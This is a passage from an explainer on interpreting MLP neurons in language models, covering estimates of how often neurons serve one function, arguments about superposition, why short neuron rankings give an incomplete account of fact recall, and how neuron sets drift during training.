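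inneratom-ai, whose measurements showed that larger models need more neurons per token, has announced a labelling study to test the 90% figure directly. Until independent labellers apply a fixed definition of "one job", the figure is best read as an experienced researcher's rough judgment.

### Two concepts at once

Anthropic's figure is narrower and measures how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the stream at the same time. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They used the J-lens to interpret output vectors and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. The "John" neuron would not count toward the 1%, although its inputs are unrelated. The 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

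The finding is reassuring because a high score would be hard to interpret if the neuron added both "John" and "volcano". But it relies on a tool that describes vectors in terms of tokens, and some important neurons may not have a natural description of that kind. *Do we need sparsity afterall?* compared highly ranked neurons across prompts and found stable roles that a list of promoted words might not reveal, such as tracking an entity or controlling where the answer goes.

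Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier work suggested that representations change from layer to layer, which would make it hard to compare neurons in a ranking that covers the whole network. If the finding holds, two neurons that add "Texas" in different layers are probably contributing to the same thing.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues on theoretical grounds that neurons should have less superposition than the stream, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference and the stream needs compression much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, the stream has 4,096 numbers per token, while 458,752 neurons write to it. Linsefors also cites *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, whose method found fewer active components in MLP blocks than there are neurons. Even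 if Linsefors is right, that many output vectors can't all be at right angles in 4,096 dimensions, so the readout of a neuron with one function may still include a few unrelated tokens.

### Readable but incomplete

A short list of neurons can be incomplete even if every neuron on it has a clear label. In Anthropic's third finding, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled facts through several paths at once.

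Suppose "Austin" leads the next-best answer by 6 logits. Ten neurons contribute 0.3 each to that lead and another hundred contribute 0.03 each, so each group contributes 3 in total. A ranking puts the ten at the top, and all of them have sensible labels such as "Texas" or "state capitals". Ablating them cuts the lead to 3, and the model still answers "Austin". The ten account for half the lead, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from their labels that they explain the whole answer, or from the unchanged answer that they don't matter.

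Stating that share beside the list would help, but the list could still omit paths that back each other up, like the saturated pair of neurons. Replacing a fact can also take far fewer changes than erasing it. Changing five neurons was enough to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento" in Gemma-2-2B, because they pushed the model toward a particular new answer without having to remove all the support for the old one.

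A list of neurons can also go out of date as training continues. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) followed 169 elements of Python through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B and recorded the 5% of neurons that responded most to each one. These sets were still changing after 2 trillion tokens. Wilam also tested 16 elements whose grammar determines a next token, and the model's performance at predicting that token had levelled off within the first 4% of training.

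At the end of training, removing the current set of neurons for one of these elements raised the loss by a median of 0.40 nats more than removing random neurons did. Removing the set chosen at 84 billion tokens raised it by only 0.14 nats more, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 14% of the neurons in that earlier set were still in the current one. Wilam chose the neurons by activation alone, so sets chosen with a gradient might be more stable. Labels may also last better through finetuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, because Shone and Dunlap found that finetuning reuses what neurons already do. But after long further training, a neuron may need a new description.
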